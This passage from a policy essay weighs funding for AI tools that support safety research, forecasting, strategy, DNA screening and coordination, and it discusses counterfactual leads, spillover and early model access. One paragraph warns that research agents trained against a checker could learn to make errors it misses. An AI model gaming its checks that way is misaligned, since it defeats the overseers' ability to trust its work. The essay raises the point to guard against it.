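A checking tool's report deserves less trust when it lists no errors than when it lists some. Suppose 300 of 1,000 papers contain one serious error, and a tool finds 60% of these errors without any false alarms. (These numbers are again invented, though the 60% matches the result of Bianchi and colleagues.) The tool would pass the 700 sound papers and 120 flawed ones, so about 15% of the papers it passed would be flawed. If it found 90% of the errors, the share would fall to 4%. A safety team should therefore use a checker to find errors, not to certify that a paper has none.

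Both tests covered mistakes with a clear right answer. Bianchi and colleagues excluded experimental design, and the Google test used only equations and proofs. Neither test shows that AI can tell whether an honesty test measures honesty, or whether ten studies share a bad assumption. The tools could still free expert reviewers to spend more time on those questions.

Tools that reproduce research have a similar limit. AI systems now do very well on at least one benchmark for rerunning a paper's code. Rerunning the code exposes missing files and wrong numbers, but if the code cuts off long transcripts, the new run will too. A more useful tool would start from the claim, write its own code and measure the result in another way. Ideally, it would also run on another company's model, to reduce the chance of shared blind spots. Haklay and colleagues found a doubtful claim about interpretability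 by remeasuring a component's behaviour instead of trusting the paper. There seems to be little evidence yet on how well AI can independently replicate alignment research in this way.

Researchers can test whether a tool helps with harder judgements. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts a task that experts find easy to judge, and measuring whether the tool brings their answers closer to the experts'. They also propose using finished research projects whose results are known to the testers but came out too late to be in the model's training data. In a third test, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team would look for them with AI help. Funders could pay for these trials before paying for a large tool.

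A checker can also lose its value if a company trains its research agents to satisfy it, because they'll learn to make mistakes that it doesn't notice, just as they would with human reviewers. The company should keep at least one checker out of training and regularly plant new errors to see how many that checker still finds.

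## Which tools would help research on strategy and on other existential risks?

Funders also have to decide how much to spend on alignment and how much on computer security or preventing pandemics, and better alignment tools won't settle that. Forethought's wider list of tools has three groups: epistemic tools for understanding what is coming, coordination tools for reaching agreements, and risk-targeted tools, which include tools for information security and screening DNA orders as well as automated alignment research.

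The groups match the steps people have to take against any danger: identify it, agree on a response and carry it out. For example, a forecaster might warn that AI will soon help amateurs make dangerous viruses. DNA companies would then have to agree to check every order, although each would save money by leaving the checks to its competitors. Someone would also have to write software that recognises a dangerous order. Even excellent software does little good if half the companies don't use it, so the most useful tool may be one that helps with whichever step is going worst.

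Many of these applications are meant to reduce risk directly instead of speeding up research. For example, a program that blocks suspicious DNA orders is a safeguard, while one that helps scientists find the orders it misses is a research tool. Most coordination tools are also safeguards. The research tools that exist are mainly for forecasting, strategy and biosecurity.

### How an AI forecaster works

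An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary language model plus software that runs it through a long research process. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked a forecaster from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the US rate of colds and similar infections would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, it had started three helper agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it answered 7%, because a vaccine would have to work against more than 200 viruses and pass its trials in time, and people would have to be willing to take it for a mild illness.

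The forecasting platform Metaculus runs much simpler bots, which all get the same instructions and a summary of the news. Each bot has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and what could lead to a yes or a no. The instructions also include a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. More elaborate systems split the question into parts and combine forecasts from several models.

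Developers can improve a forecasting tool by testing it on past events. They give the model only documents from before an event, compare its forecast with what happened, change the software and try again. Human forecasters can't practise this way, because they remember the outcome. The method fails if later information has leaked into the documents or the model's training data.

A forecast of 70% isn't wrong just because the event doesn't happen, so forecasters need a score that works over many questions. Metaculus compares two teams by the probabilities they gave to the outcome that occurred:

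score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / humans' probability)

Suppose the humans' forecast is 80% and the bots' is 70%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7/0.8) = −13.4. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.3/0.2) = +40.5. If 80% was the right forecast, the bots lose points four times out of five and gain a larger amount the other time, for an average loss of about 2.6 points per question.

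### Bots against people

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how a team of the ten best bots has scored against ten professional forecasters. Negative scores mean the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Bots' average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
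| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap has almost disappeared, and the summer difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), but the teams may still differ in skill. In spring, they shared only 99 questions, and the confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37. That includes the 2.6 points in the example above, so a tournament of this size can't distinguish equal skill from one team saying 70% on every question where the right answer is 80%. Individual professionals also still have an edge. In summer, they took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring.

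On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to humans and bots, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included the price of Brent crude and whether a hantavirus outbreak would reach at least five people who hadn't been passengers on the MV Hondius. The people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best, so the matches against professionals are a harder test. But the result was a big change from the three previous cups, in which Metaculus's own simple bots finished 37th, 23rd and 33rd, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

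The Forecasting Research Institute runs a separate test, ForecastBench. Some of its questions come from data series such as share prices, while others come from prediction markets and more often require judgement about one-off events. In July, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One system ranked above them on the market questions. But the superforecasters had last made predictions in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate how they would do now. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim on these grounds. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the firm also says it suspects that some entrants copy live market prices. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but both objections are reasonable.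 The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good software seems to help, and it needn't cost much. In spring 2026, for the first time, none of the simple Metaculus bots reached the top ten in the bot tournament, although one of them had won it in early 2025. The developer who won the September cup estimates that he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot, which beat four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million. Adding more bots stops helping at some point, since a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08 against the professionals.

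### The forecasts that strategy needs

Someone choosing a strategy wants conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if they act. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on these about a year earlier and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary forecasts. The experts he spoke to expected AI to improve gradually but thought it was still behind the best superforecasters at conditional forecasting.

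Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. In an invented example, AI is equally likely to turn out very dangerous or fairly safe, and a strict law would cut the risk of disaster by a quarter either way. Governments are more likely to pass the law if they see danger:

| | Chance that the law passes | Disaster with the law | Disaster without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is very dangerous | 80% | 30% | 40% |
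| AI is fairly safe | 20% | 3% | 4% |

If the law passes, the chance of disaster is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 3% = 24.6%. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 4% = 11.2%. A perfect forecaster would therefore report that disaster is more than twice as likely if the law passes, and a careless reader would oppose the law even though it reduces the risk.

The remedy is to ask about each row separately. Ten yes-or-no background facts give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for an AI. At least one company does something like this, though Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. The institute tests causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

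AI forecasters also have a poor record on AI itself. Alexander writes that human and AI superforecasters have underestimated progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the famous Millennium Problems in mathematics by the end of the year. Some experts see these underestimates as one large correlated miss, which may not recur. Others suspect that starting from historical averages works badly for AI, though it works well elsewhere. Either way, this is a serious weakness for people who want advice on AI risk. There is also little evidence on forecasts that look many years ahead, because researchers would have to wait for the answers.

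The natural users of an AI forecaster are funders, safety teams and civil servants. They can check its accuracy by recording its answers to questions that resolve within weeks. But even accurate forecasts can be useless to them. A funder who would support a project unless its chance of failure exceeded 50% would make the same decision whether that chance was 20% or 30%. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a Telling the Future piece whose writer works with the forecasting company Preseen, suggests that knowing how to use forecasts may now be harder than producing them.

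A funder could test whether AI forecasts improve its grant decisions by making provisional decisions on 60 applications and then looking at forecasts for a random half. If the forecasts changed some decisions, and the projects in that half later did better, that would be evidence that the forecasts helped, though 60 applications are probably too few to detect a small effect. A research team could learn faster by forecasting its own experiments, since many finish within days.

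### An assistant for strategy and philosophy

Strategy papers often rest on a long chain of assumptions, some of them unstated. In 2025, Telling the Future claimed that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later, its author thought they were close to doing so. A foundation that had relied on the earlier claim when it hired human forecasters, planned its research and turned down a software grant should now review all three decisions.

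Forethought suggests that AI could carry each new piece of information through a database and highlight where the strategy may need a rethink. The database must store each conclusion with the claims that support it, so that when a claim changes, the assistant can follow the links and ask a person to review the affected conclusions. Some will still hold; for example, the foundation may still want human forecasters for questions about the 2040s. Software can follow these links easily, but noticing an assumption that nobody wrote down is difficult.

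The assistant should also search for objections and rank them by how much they would change the conclusion. For example, Shah objected to Wehner's forecast on the grounds that feedback in capability research will get slower, which is more useful than a hundred minor complaints. Researchers could test an assistant by giving it the forecast without the comments and checking whether it raises Shah's objection. They would need a model that wasn't trained on the discussion, and many other cases with a known decisive objection.

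Philosophy matters here because people might make a moral mistake without noticing it, for instance about which digital minds can suffer. An AI assistant could find a case where a principle has an absurd consequence, or show that two arguments use the same word in different senses. People could check findings like these much more easily than they could check whether the assistant's overall view is right.

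Carlsmith's favourable view of AI's philosophical work is encouraging. So are the objections that AI reviewers raised in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, although the agents in that study made poor use of them. Together with the weak results on conditional forecasts, this evidence suggests building an assistant that criticises and keeps track of arguments before one that recommends a strategy.

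Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) goes further with the idea of "scenario planning on tap", in which people would ask for a coherent story about where a decision might lead. Such stories can help people notice possibilities, but a detailed story can also seem more probable than it is. If a story has five steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a 33% chance of coming true. The tool should therefore show the probability of the whole story next to it.

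The likely users of such assistants are researchers, foundation staff and government analysts. Lizka Vaintrob, who co-wrote Forethought's proposal, worries about adoption and suggests building for particular decision-makers who already want help. To check the output, a tester could take a set of papers in which experts have mapped which conclusions depend on which facts, change one fact, and count the affected conclusions the assistant misses and the unaffected ones it flags. To find out whether decisions improve, an organisation could give the assistant to half of its teams and have outsiders judge each team's choices a year later, without knowing which teams had used it. Their judgement would be imperfect, but it would be a better measure than users' reports of whether the tool felt helpful.

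### Biosecurity and biological time

Pathogen surveillance means looking for dangerous diseases before hospitals notice an outbreak. Laboratories can collect samples from patients or sewage, read the genetic material in them and compare it with known pathogens. AI might help them recognise an unfamiliar virus or tell a growing outbreak from random variation.

How much that helps depends on the other steps. In an invented example, infections double every 3.5 days, collecting, transporting and sequencing a sample takes five days, and analysis takes two more. Infections quadruple during those seven days. If AI made the analysis instantaneous, they would grow by a factor of 2.7 instead, so the outbreak would be a third smaller when it is detected. Sampling every day instead of once a week would require staff and equipment rather than better software, but it would cut the average wait for the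 next sample by three days and make the outbreak 45% smaller.

Public health agencies would use these tools. An agency can test them by secretly adding harmless, known genetic material to some samples and measuring how often and how quickly the system reports it. The tools would improve decisions if they helped agencies respond earlier without many more false alarms, which an agency could measure in exercises with simulated outbreaks.

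Screening is meant to keep dangerous material from reaching the wrong people. Companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with known dangerous ones and check who the customer is. AI makes these comparisons less reliable because it can design a protein that works like a known one but has a different sequence. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes an October 2025 study in which some AI-redesigned sequences evaded screening software in computer tests. Screening companies distributed fixes before the study appeared.

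DNA screening companies need software that recognises what a sequence does. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported on 2 October that the US standard would change on the 13th from judging sequences by resemblance to judging them by function, but that the government hadn't published the guidance it had promised. Research tools could help by predicting the function of unfamiliar sequences and by searching for gaps in screening. Only vetted biosecurity researchers and screening companies should use tools that search for gaps, since a list of gaps would also help an attacker.

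Computer tests can show that software missed a sequence, but not that the sequence is dangerous. The 2025 study didn't claim that the missed sequences were dangerous. Making the proteins to find out could itself be dangerous, as could testing alignment directly.

Even safe experiments take time. In another invented example, a vaccine study takes two weeks to design and ten weeks to grow cells and wait for immune responses. Instant design would only shorten it from twelve weeks to ten. AI could save far more time by choosing better experiments, so that scientists need three rounds instead of six. In a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 and an automated laboratory tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in six rounds. The cost of the ingredients for a test protein fell from $698 to $422 per gram, although people still had to keep the laboratory running.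 Testing thousands of variants would be harder in an animal study.

Screening has an unusually clear definition of success. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. More than 80% of providers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Legitimate customers should still get DNA cheaply and without much trouble, which guards against software that scores well by rejecting every order.

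Software alone won't achieve these targets. The policy that the US announced on 5 November, which experts discuss in the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers that screen. It takes effect in stages over 340 days. It doesn't cover privately funded researchers or DNA-making machines already in use, and the agency in charge may be underfunded. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that Congress could extend screening to everyone else. That would help more than a small gain in accuracy at companies that already screen.

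### When better coordination does harm

Coordination tools could bring such laws about sooner. Vaintrob imagines that each party to a negotiation has an AI delegate briefed on what that party wants and is willing to reveal. The delegates could go through a huge number of proposals and bring back the few that everyone might accept. An AI that both sides trust could also inspect a country's data centre, confirm that nobody there is breaking an agreement, and then delete everything else it had learned.

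Forethought warns that some of these tools could also let a small group gain power and keep it at everyone else's expense. People who plot to seize power often fail because they can't agree on how to share it or trust one another to keep a secret. A tool that solves those problems for governments would also solve them for plotters.

Forethought considers tools for making commitments especially risky. If a government could prove that its AI would carry out a threat no matter what, it could extort concessions from its rivals, and every rival would have a reason to commit first. People might also permanently bind themselves to a decision they later regret. For example, an AI might enforce a treaty for a hundred years even though its drafters misunderstood the problem.

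These dangers are a reason to begin with narrow tools. An inspector that confirms one fact about a data centre seems much safer than a general system for making unbreakable promises, though its builders would still have to prove that it forgets everything else it saw. Researchers can test the tools in simulated negotiations, which should include some where two parties try to exploit a third.

### Should these tools come before alignment tools?

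Better strategy could improve every other kind of work, including the choice of alignment tools. If an alignment tool makes 100 researchers 1.5 times as productive, it adds the equivalent of 50 researchers. A strategy tool would add as much if it moved 50 people from useless projects to useful ones. Forecasts and agreements might also give alignment researchers more time, which they would need if faster coding weren't enough to meet the deadline.

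But if only one in five of the 50 people follows the advice and moves, the strategy tool adds ten researchers, and it may be impossible to tell which of them moved because of the tool. A bad recommendation can also do more damage than a bad experiment, especially if every funder asks the same model and makes the same mistake. The benefits of an alignment tool are easier to see when the problem has a reliable score.

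Commercial demand further weakens the case for ordinary forecasting tools. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds are already buying AI forecasting. Hedge funds have much less reason to pay for a test of whether AI can predict the effects of a safety policy, or for a database that tracks the assumptions behind a foundation's grants.

Alignment tools for measurable problems therefore look like the safer investment for now, but funders should set aside some money for trials of strategy tools. A trial could cover a few dozen real decisions and reveal the forecasts to decision-makers for a random half of them. It would cost little compared with a $2.5 million automation project and could show whether anyone acts on the forecasts. Screening research doesn't need to wait for such a trial, because testers can already measure how many dangerous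 sequences a new tool catches and how many harmless orders it blocks.

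## Would a useful tool appear anyway, and could building it do harm?

Hedge funds already pay for AI forecasting, so a charity that builds its own forecaster may have it only a few weeks before companies would have sold the charity an equally good one. A tool's counterfactual lead is how much earlier it comes into use because someone invested in it. If a grant puts a tool into use in March and a company would otherwise have released an equivalent in September, the lead is six months.

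Tools keep improving after their release, so a lead can shrink. Persistence is how long the lead lasts before commercial products or better models eliminate it. If the company's product catches up in December, the lead has lasted nine months. The lead could last much longer if early users supply data that keep each new version ahead.

### When three months are enough

Forethought doesn't expect anyone to bring an important tool forward by decades, because companies tend to build valuable applications soon after they become possible. Deliberate effort may bring the most profitable or fashionable tools forward by only a few months or even weeks. The gain could be many months or even years for tools that earn little, are hard to imagine or depend on something besides AI.

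A short lead can matter a great deal if it means a protective capability arrives before the danger it guards against. Suppose that a model released on 1 June 2028 can redesign a dangerous protein so that existing screening software misses orders for its DNA. (All the dates in this example are invented.) Without a special effort, DNA companies would not install software that recognises such proteins until 15 August, which would give attackers 75 days to place orders. With a three-month lead, the companies would install it on 15 May, 17 days before the model's release. The lead would prevent that 75-day gap even if a commercial product caught up in September.

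The same three-month lead would make no difference if the model came out in 2030, since the software would be ready either way. If the model came out in January 2028, the software would be late either way, but attackers would have three months less. Nobody knows such dates in advance. If the release were equally likely on any day of a three-year period that includes both installation dates, a three-month lead would have a 1 in 12 chance of getting the software installed before the release instead of after it. A funder shouldn't count on any one grant to do this, though giving attackers less time also helps.

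Even if no one plans it, automation could change the order in which technologies arrive. Chan and colleagues point out that if AI can speed up forecasting more easily than weapons development, people will have better warnings at every level of danger. If AI speeds up capability research more than safety research, the order gets worse by default.

### Four ways to gain a lead

The first way is to collect data and build tests. An alignment team could save its working notes, failed experiments and discussions along with the finished paper, so that a later model can learn how researchers get from a vague worry to a result. A reliable way to score a model's work can help even more because it lets the model practise without people, as AlphaGo did by playing Go against itself. Forethought suggests that a prize for better benchmarks may sometimes achieve more than collecting data directly.

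A commenter on Forethought's proposal thought collecting the notes would take little time and could wait. Researchers rarely delete old documents, so someone could ask for them when a model is ready to learn from them. But organisations may not want to share private drafts, and each might have to train its own AI. One of the proposal's authors replied that some of the most valuable records belong to other people, such as international negotiators, and that it may be better to work out how AI could practise such skills against itself. The commenter is probably right about alignment notes. Tests are different because most don't exist yet and somebody has to check them by hand.

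Builders can also improve the software around a model or train the model further for one job. This sometimes gives a large, immediate gain, as it did for Google's paper checker, but the next model may make the work unnecessary. Forethought still considers it worthwhile if the gain comes at a critical time or helps people produce data for later tools. Teams outside the AI companies also can't always train the strongest models. *Model access for third-parties*, a post from mid-2026, expects this limit to matter little for work that resembles what the companies do themselves. For other work, such as policy or conceptual research, it recommends that outsiders build tests for the companies to train on.

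Computing power is the third means. When agents do much of the research, whoever allocates the computing decides which research goes faster. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that gives 50% of its computing to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, and that would take 18 months to reach AI that surpasses top human experts. In the model, the speed of capability research grows with the square root of its computing. If the company moves five points from capability research to safety, safety research gets twice as much computing and capability research runs at √(45/50) = 0.95 of its former speed. Gan's equations imply that the company would then reach that AI less than three weeks late. If the five points come from customers instead, the company reaches it on the original date.

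These numbers come from a scenario, and the square root is an assumption. In that scenario, shifting more of the customers' computing to safety, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The 75% is an input, so the result mainly shows that reallocating computing could matter a lot even without slowing capability research.

Tool builders rarely control the computing power they need, and promises about it are hard to enforce. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, former employee Leike later claimed that the company hadn't kept the commitment, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, reaffirmed it in 2024. Even a company that keeps such a pledge may give safety a shrinking share of its computing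 power. If the total doubled every year, 20% of the original amount would be 1.25% of the total after four years. To check such a pledge, outsiders would also have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which Gan notes is harder than measuring how much computing power a company uses.

The last means is to make a tool easier to adopt. If a ministry likes an AI forecaster but won't send it confidential documents, a version that runs on the ministry's own computers could help more than a better forecast. Forethought also suggests improving interfaces, building a trusted brand and preparing institutions to adopt a tool quickly. The commenter thought contractors could handle the interfaces, since that work doesn't require understanding alignment. The author answered that this affects who should do the work but not whether it's a priority. A good interface or a trusted brand won't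 help much if the tool gives bad answers, and some institutions will take years to change their procedures anyway.

Most work on protective tools needs nobody's permission, which Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives as one reason to concentrate on speeding them up rather than slowing down dangerous tools. A team that wants to build a safety test can build it, but an investor who abandons a risky project may not stop it, because another investor can fund it.

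### Why a lead may vanish

Companies may have already taken the best opportunities, leaving little to gain from further work. Forethought suggests looking for tools with few paying customers. Researchers in the 2022 survey wanted help with coding and keeping up with the literature. Companies now sell tools for both, but a test for whether a model deceives its developers has far fewer buyers.

A grant can also displace work that others would have funded. Suppose a foundation gives $2 million to a forecasting start-up, and an investor who would have provided the same amount puts it into a delivery company instead. The start-up has no more money than it would have had without the grant, so the lead is zero. Forethought replies that investors may take a year or two to adjust, which leaves time for a useful lead. A funder can also attract private money by showing that a product works. Forethought's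 *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes that governments offer grants, prizes or advance market commitments (promises to pay for a tool once it meets an agreed standard). These would give the investor a reason to add money instead of withdrawing it.

Later AI may make the work easy to replicate. If five people spend a year building a database that AI agents could build in a week in 2029, their head start ends in 2029. Waiting would save five person-years of labour but give up that head start. Forethought recommends choosing work that AI will be slow to take over, especially work that needs human participants or biological experiments.

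The fourth danger is a change in technical approach. Deep learning made earlier translation software obsolete, and a new kind of AI could do the same to a carefully built research agent. Forethought therefore advises builders to aim for short leads, because the near future is easier to predict, and to favor good datasets over software that works with only one model.

It's hard to follow all this advice in one project. Software built for this month's model can provide a lead immediately, but that lead may disappear within months. A dataset may stay useful for years, but it has no effect until someone trains on it. Forethought shows that a useful lead is possible but doesn't measure how long past leads lasted, so any estimate of a lead's length in a grant application is a guess. A funder could at least ask applicants who else would build the tool, when, and what would make them start sooner.

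The commenter raised this question most forcefully about forecasting and negotiation tools. Politicians would love to know which policies will be popular, and companies would pay for help with mergers, so others will mostly build such tools anyway. Companies have less reason to automate research on AI safety, governance and strategy. The commenter therefore wanted people who worry about existential risk to focus on that research, where they also have more expertise.

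The author agreed that these tools would eventually find a market, but said the aim was to get them sooner, even if only slightly. It also wasn't obvious that the tools most useful against existential risk would be among the most profitable. And the argument that the work would happen anyway could apply to safety research too, since whoever is winning the race to build powerful AI has an obvious interest in keeping it under control.

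That last reply is only partly convincing. A company loses customers if its model follows instructions hidden in a web page, so it will probably pay for research on prompt injection. It has a weaker commercial reason to study failures that haven't yet hurt anyone, or that would mainly harm other people. The best opportunities for a longer lead are probably in studying those failures and in building specialised versions of forecasting and negotiation tools.

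### When capability research speeds up too

A tool for safety research may also speed up work on more capable AI, an effect called spillover. Charlie Steiner described this problem in *Take 2*, a short essay from December 2022. He had once thought people could work out what they want from AI faster by themselves than by building tools to help. He changed his mind when he realised that a better autocomplete, literature search or coding assistant could be useful without being a trustworthy agent with the goal of solving alignment.

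But everyone else wants those things too. Steiner argued that improving them means other people get them sooner, even if the builders don't share their model. He thought the most popular tools might help philosophy but were much more likely to favour engineering, which would speed everything up and make it harder for people to react. He still supported having some people apply such tools to alignment.

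In the 2026 experiments, agents were much better at engineering than at open research questions, which fits his guess. It's less clear that a safety team's tools contribute much to the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic already spend heavily on coding agents, so a small charity's general coding agent would hardly speed up either those companies or safety research. The worrying case is a general tool well ahead of what companies have, because both its benefit and its spillover could be large.

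Some people object to anything that might bring very powerful AI closer. Forethought replies that many applications are peripheral to AI progress. A negotiation assistant, for example, doesn't help anyone train a better model. It might speed AI up by adding to the excitement that attracts investment, or slow it down by drawing talented people away from other AI work, but Forethought expects the net effect to be very small. Automated alignment research is less peripheral, since its methods may transfer to other research. In that case, Forethought weighs the benefit of having the tool earlier against how much better prepared the world would be if powerful AI came later.

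A tool that speeds up both kinds of research by 30% doesn't improve the ratio between them, but it can change the order of events. In this example, again with invented numbers, a safety method needs 30 months of work at today's speed, and the dangerous system it's meant for needs 24. A relevant law will take 20 months whatever researchers do.

| Months from now | No tool | Both 30% faster | Only safety 30% faster |
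|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Dangerous system arrives | 24 | 18.5 | 24 |
| Safety method is ready | 30 | 23.1 | 23.1 |

When work on both speeds up, the safety method still takes 1.25 times as long as the dangerous system. The period without protection shrinks from 6 months to 4.6, which may help somewhat, but the law now arrives after the dangerous system instead of four months before it.

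The last column shows that absolute time matters when something other than the tool fixes the date of the danger, such as the construction of a data centre or the work of a rival who doesn't have the tool. Finishing the safety method seven months sooner is then enough. But if spillover from the tool speeds up the dangerous project by more than 4%, the method is late again.

Nobody has measured these percentages for a real tool. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies compare surveys of their safety and capability teams, which is fairly easy, or run controlled trials on both safety and capability tasks, which takes much more effort. Because people judge their own gains so badly, a company should run at least a few trials.

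### Ways to limit spillover

The simplest precaution is to choose a narrow tool. A test set for deception or a program that checks DNA orders is much less useful to capability researchers than a general research agent. Forethought has proposed a similar approach to government policy. An international project would restrict the training of large models that can automate AI research, while governments would encourage helpful ones, such as AI for forecasting. Forethought acknowledges that further training might turn a permitted model into a prohibited one. A reader also asked where to draw the line, since many abilities that help with forecasting or policy would presumably also help with AI research.

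Builders can also choose not to share a tool or what they learned from building it. Anthropic defended its redactions in METR's assessment by saying the details could accelerate other AI developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish called the redactions a trade-off because they also make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A safety group that keeps its tools private faces a similar problem, because other safety groups can't use the tools or find mistakes in them.

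A compromise is to share a tool only with people who will use it for protection. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) develops this approach for computer security, where developers could give defenders better access to AI than they give everyone else. The paper notes that developers need much more detailed threat models before they can decide who should get how much access. Alignment adds a difficulty, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make the model a better product.

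### Early access for safety teams

An AI company could let its safety researchers use each new model before its capability researchers do. Suppose, for illustration, that the old model doubles a researcher's output, the new one multiplies it by 2.5, and a new model arrives every four months. If safety researchers get the new model a month earlier, each does 4 × 2.5 = 10 months' worth of unaided work in those four months, while each capability researcher does 2 + 3 × 2.5 = 9.5. That is a relative gain of about 5%, or 14% if the new model multiplied output by 4 instead. So a short head start helps only a little unless each model is a big improvement. The safety team would also be the first to run the least tested model in its systems.

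Researchers outside the AI companies first need to avoid falling behind. *Model access for third-parties* predicts that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. It uses an AI Futures Project forecast for February 2029, in which the best internal model makes software research 84 times as fast, a model three months older makes it 9 times as fast, and one six months older makes it 3.3 times as fast. These numbers are speculative, and the post says they probably exaggerate the gap because AI helps less with the kinds of work outsiders do. It still argues that equal access might be worth more to outside organisations than having ten times as many staff.

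No developer seems to have publicly committed to giving safety teams first use of every new model. The closest example is in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In August, a significant number of research workloads were still on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, and the company said it was moving safety and alignment work first. That gave safety researchers priority during a temporary shortage but didn't commit OpenAI to doing the same with future models.

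Companies have given outsiders early access to models mostly for study, not to speed up the outsiders' own research. OpenAI shared GPT-4 with a few safety researchers before its release, according to *AI labs can boost external safety research*, and OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* later invited researchers to build evaluations, among other things. In November 2026 the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that these assessors will get some of the same internal resources as OpenAI's own researchers, and that Apollo's access includes some unreleased models. But the assessors' job is to assess OpenAI's models and safeguards. An alignment group that wants an unreleased model to write its code or criticise its arguments would need a different agreement.

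Support for ordinary research use has been modest. In July 2025, Anthropic offered safety researchers $1,000 in credits, sometimes more, under its standard usage policies, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025). The median OpenAI researcher now uses $1,000 worth of AI in less than two days.

Safeguards can also hinder safety research. In the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, an AI control researcher said that restrictions on cyber-related requests had become a huge problem, including on Claude Opus 4.8. Another commenter said that Apollo didn't have access to Anthropic's newer Fable model without its strict filters on AI research. Such filters can limit spillover, but here they also affected safety researchers. Some companies let security researchers apply for looser cyber restrictions, and a similar scheme for vetted alignment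 researchers would probably help more than additional credits.

Delaying public releases would widen the gap. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that a delay would hold back technical safety research and tools for forecasting and coordination, while the companies' own staff could keep using the new models. A delay is easier to defend if outside safety researchers get access in the meantime. For them to benefit, the developer would have to state who qualifies, how soon they get each model, how much computing power they can use and which filters it will remove.

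## When is it better to wait for later models?

A team with access to the newest model still has to decide whether to build a tool now or wait for the next model. Scientists who run large simulations have long faced a similar choice, because a simulation started on today's computer may finish later than the same one started next year on a much faster computer.

Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked out how long to wait. The paper is partly a joke (it took two days to write, and its lazy scientist spends the wait at the beach), but the mathematics is sound. Suppose computers double in speed every d months, and a job would take W months on a computer bought today. Someone who waits s months before buying one will finish after

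T = s + W·2^(−s/d)

months. The second term is the time the job takes on the newer computer. Near any given moment, waiting another month shortens that time at a rate of (ln 2/d) × W·2^(−s/d) months per month. Waiting brings the finish closer as long as this rate is above 1, and it stops helping when the job would take exactly d/ln 2 months on a new computer. The best wait is therefore

s = (d/ln 2) × ln(W·ln 2/d)

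Gottbrath and colleagues used a doubling time of 18 months, which makes d/ln 2 about 26 months. A job shorter than that finishes soonest if it starts immediately. A 41-month job finishes about three months sooner if the scientist waits a year before starting it.

If AI doubled the speed of a research project every four months, d/ln 2 would be only 5.8 months. A team with a 12-month project would finish soonest by waiting 4.2 months and then working for 5.8, finishing at month 10.

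### Tools that improve during the project

This assumes that the scientist keeps the same computer until the job is done. In *Interstellar Travel*, Kennedy (2006) applied similar reasoning to starships, which may be overtaken by faster ships that leave later. The business professor Ethan Mollick applied it to AI projects in *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*, an essay from when GPT-4 was still the best model. One of his readers pointed out that a starship's crew can't fit a new engine on the way, but people in the middle of an AI project can switch to a better model. When they switch, they keep their data, tests and knowledge of the problem.

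If a team always uses the latest tools, its speed after t months is 2^(t/d) times today's. By month T, a team that started at once has done (d/ln 2) × (2^(T/d) − 1) months' worth of work at today's speed. Setting this equal to W gives the finishing time:

T = d × log₂(1 + W·ln 2/d)

For the 12-month project, that is about 6.5 months. The table compares the possible plans:

| Plan | Starts at month | Months of work | Finishes at month |
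|---|---|---|---|
| Start now, never upgrade | 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Wait, never upgrade | 4.2 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
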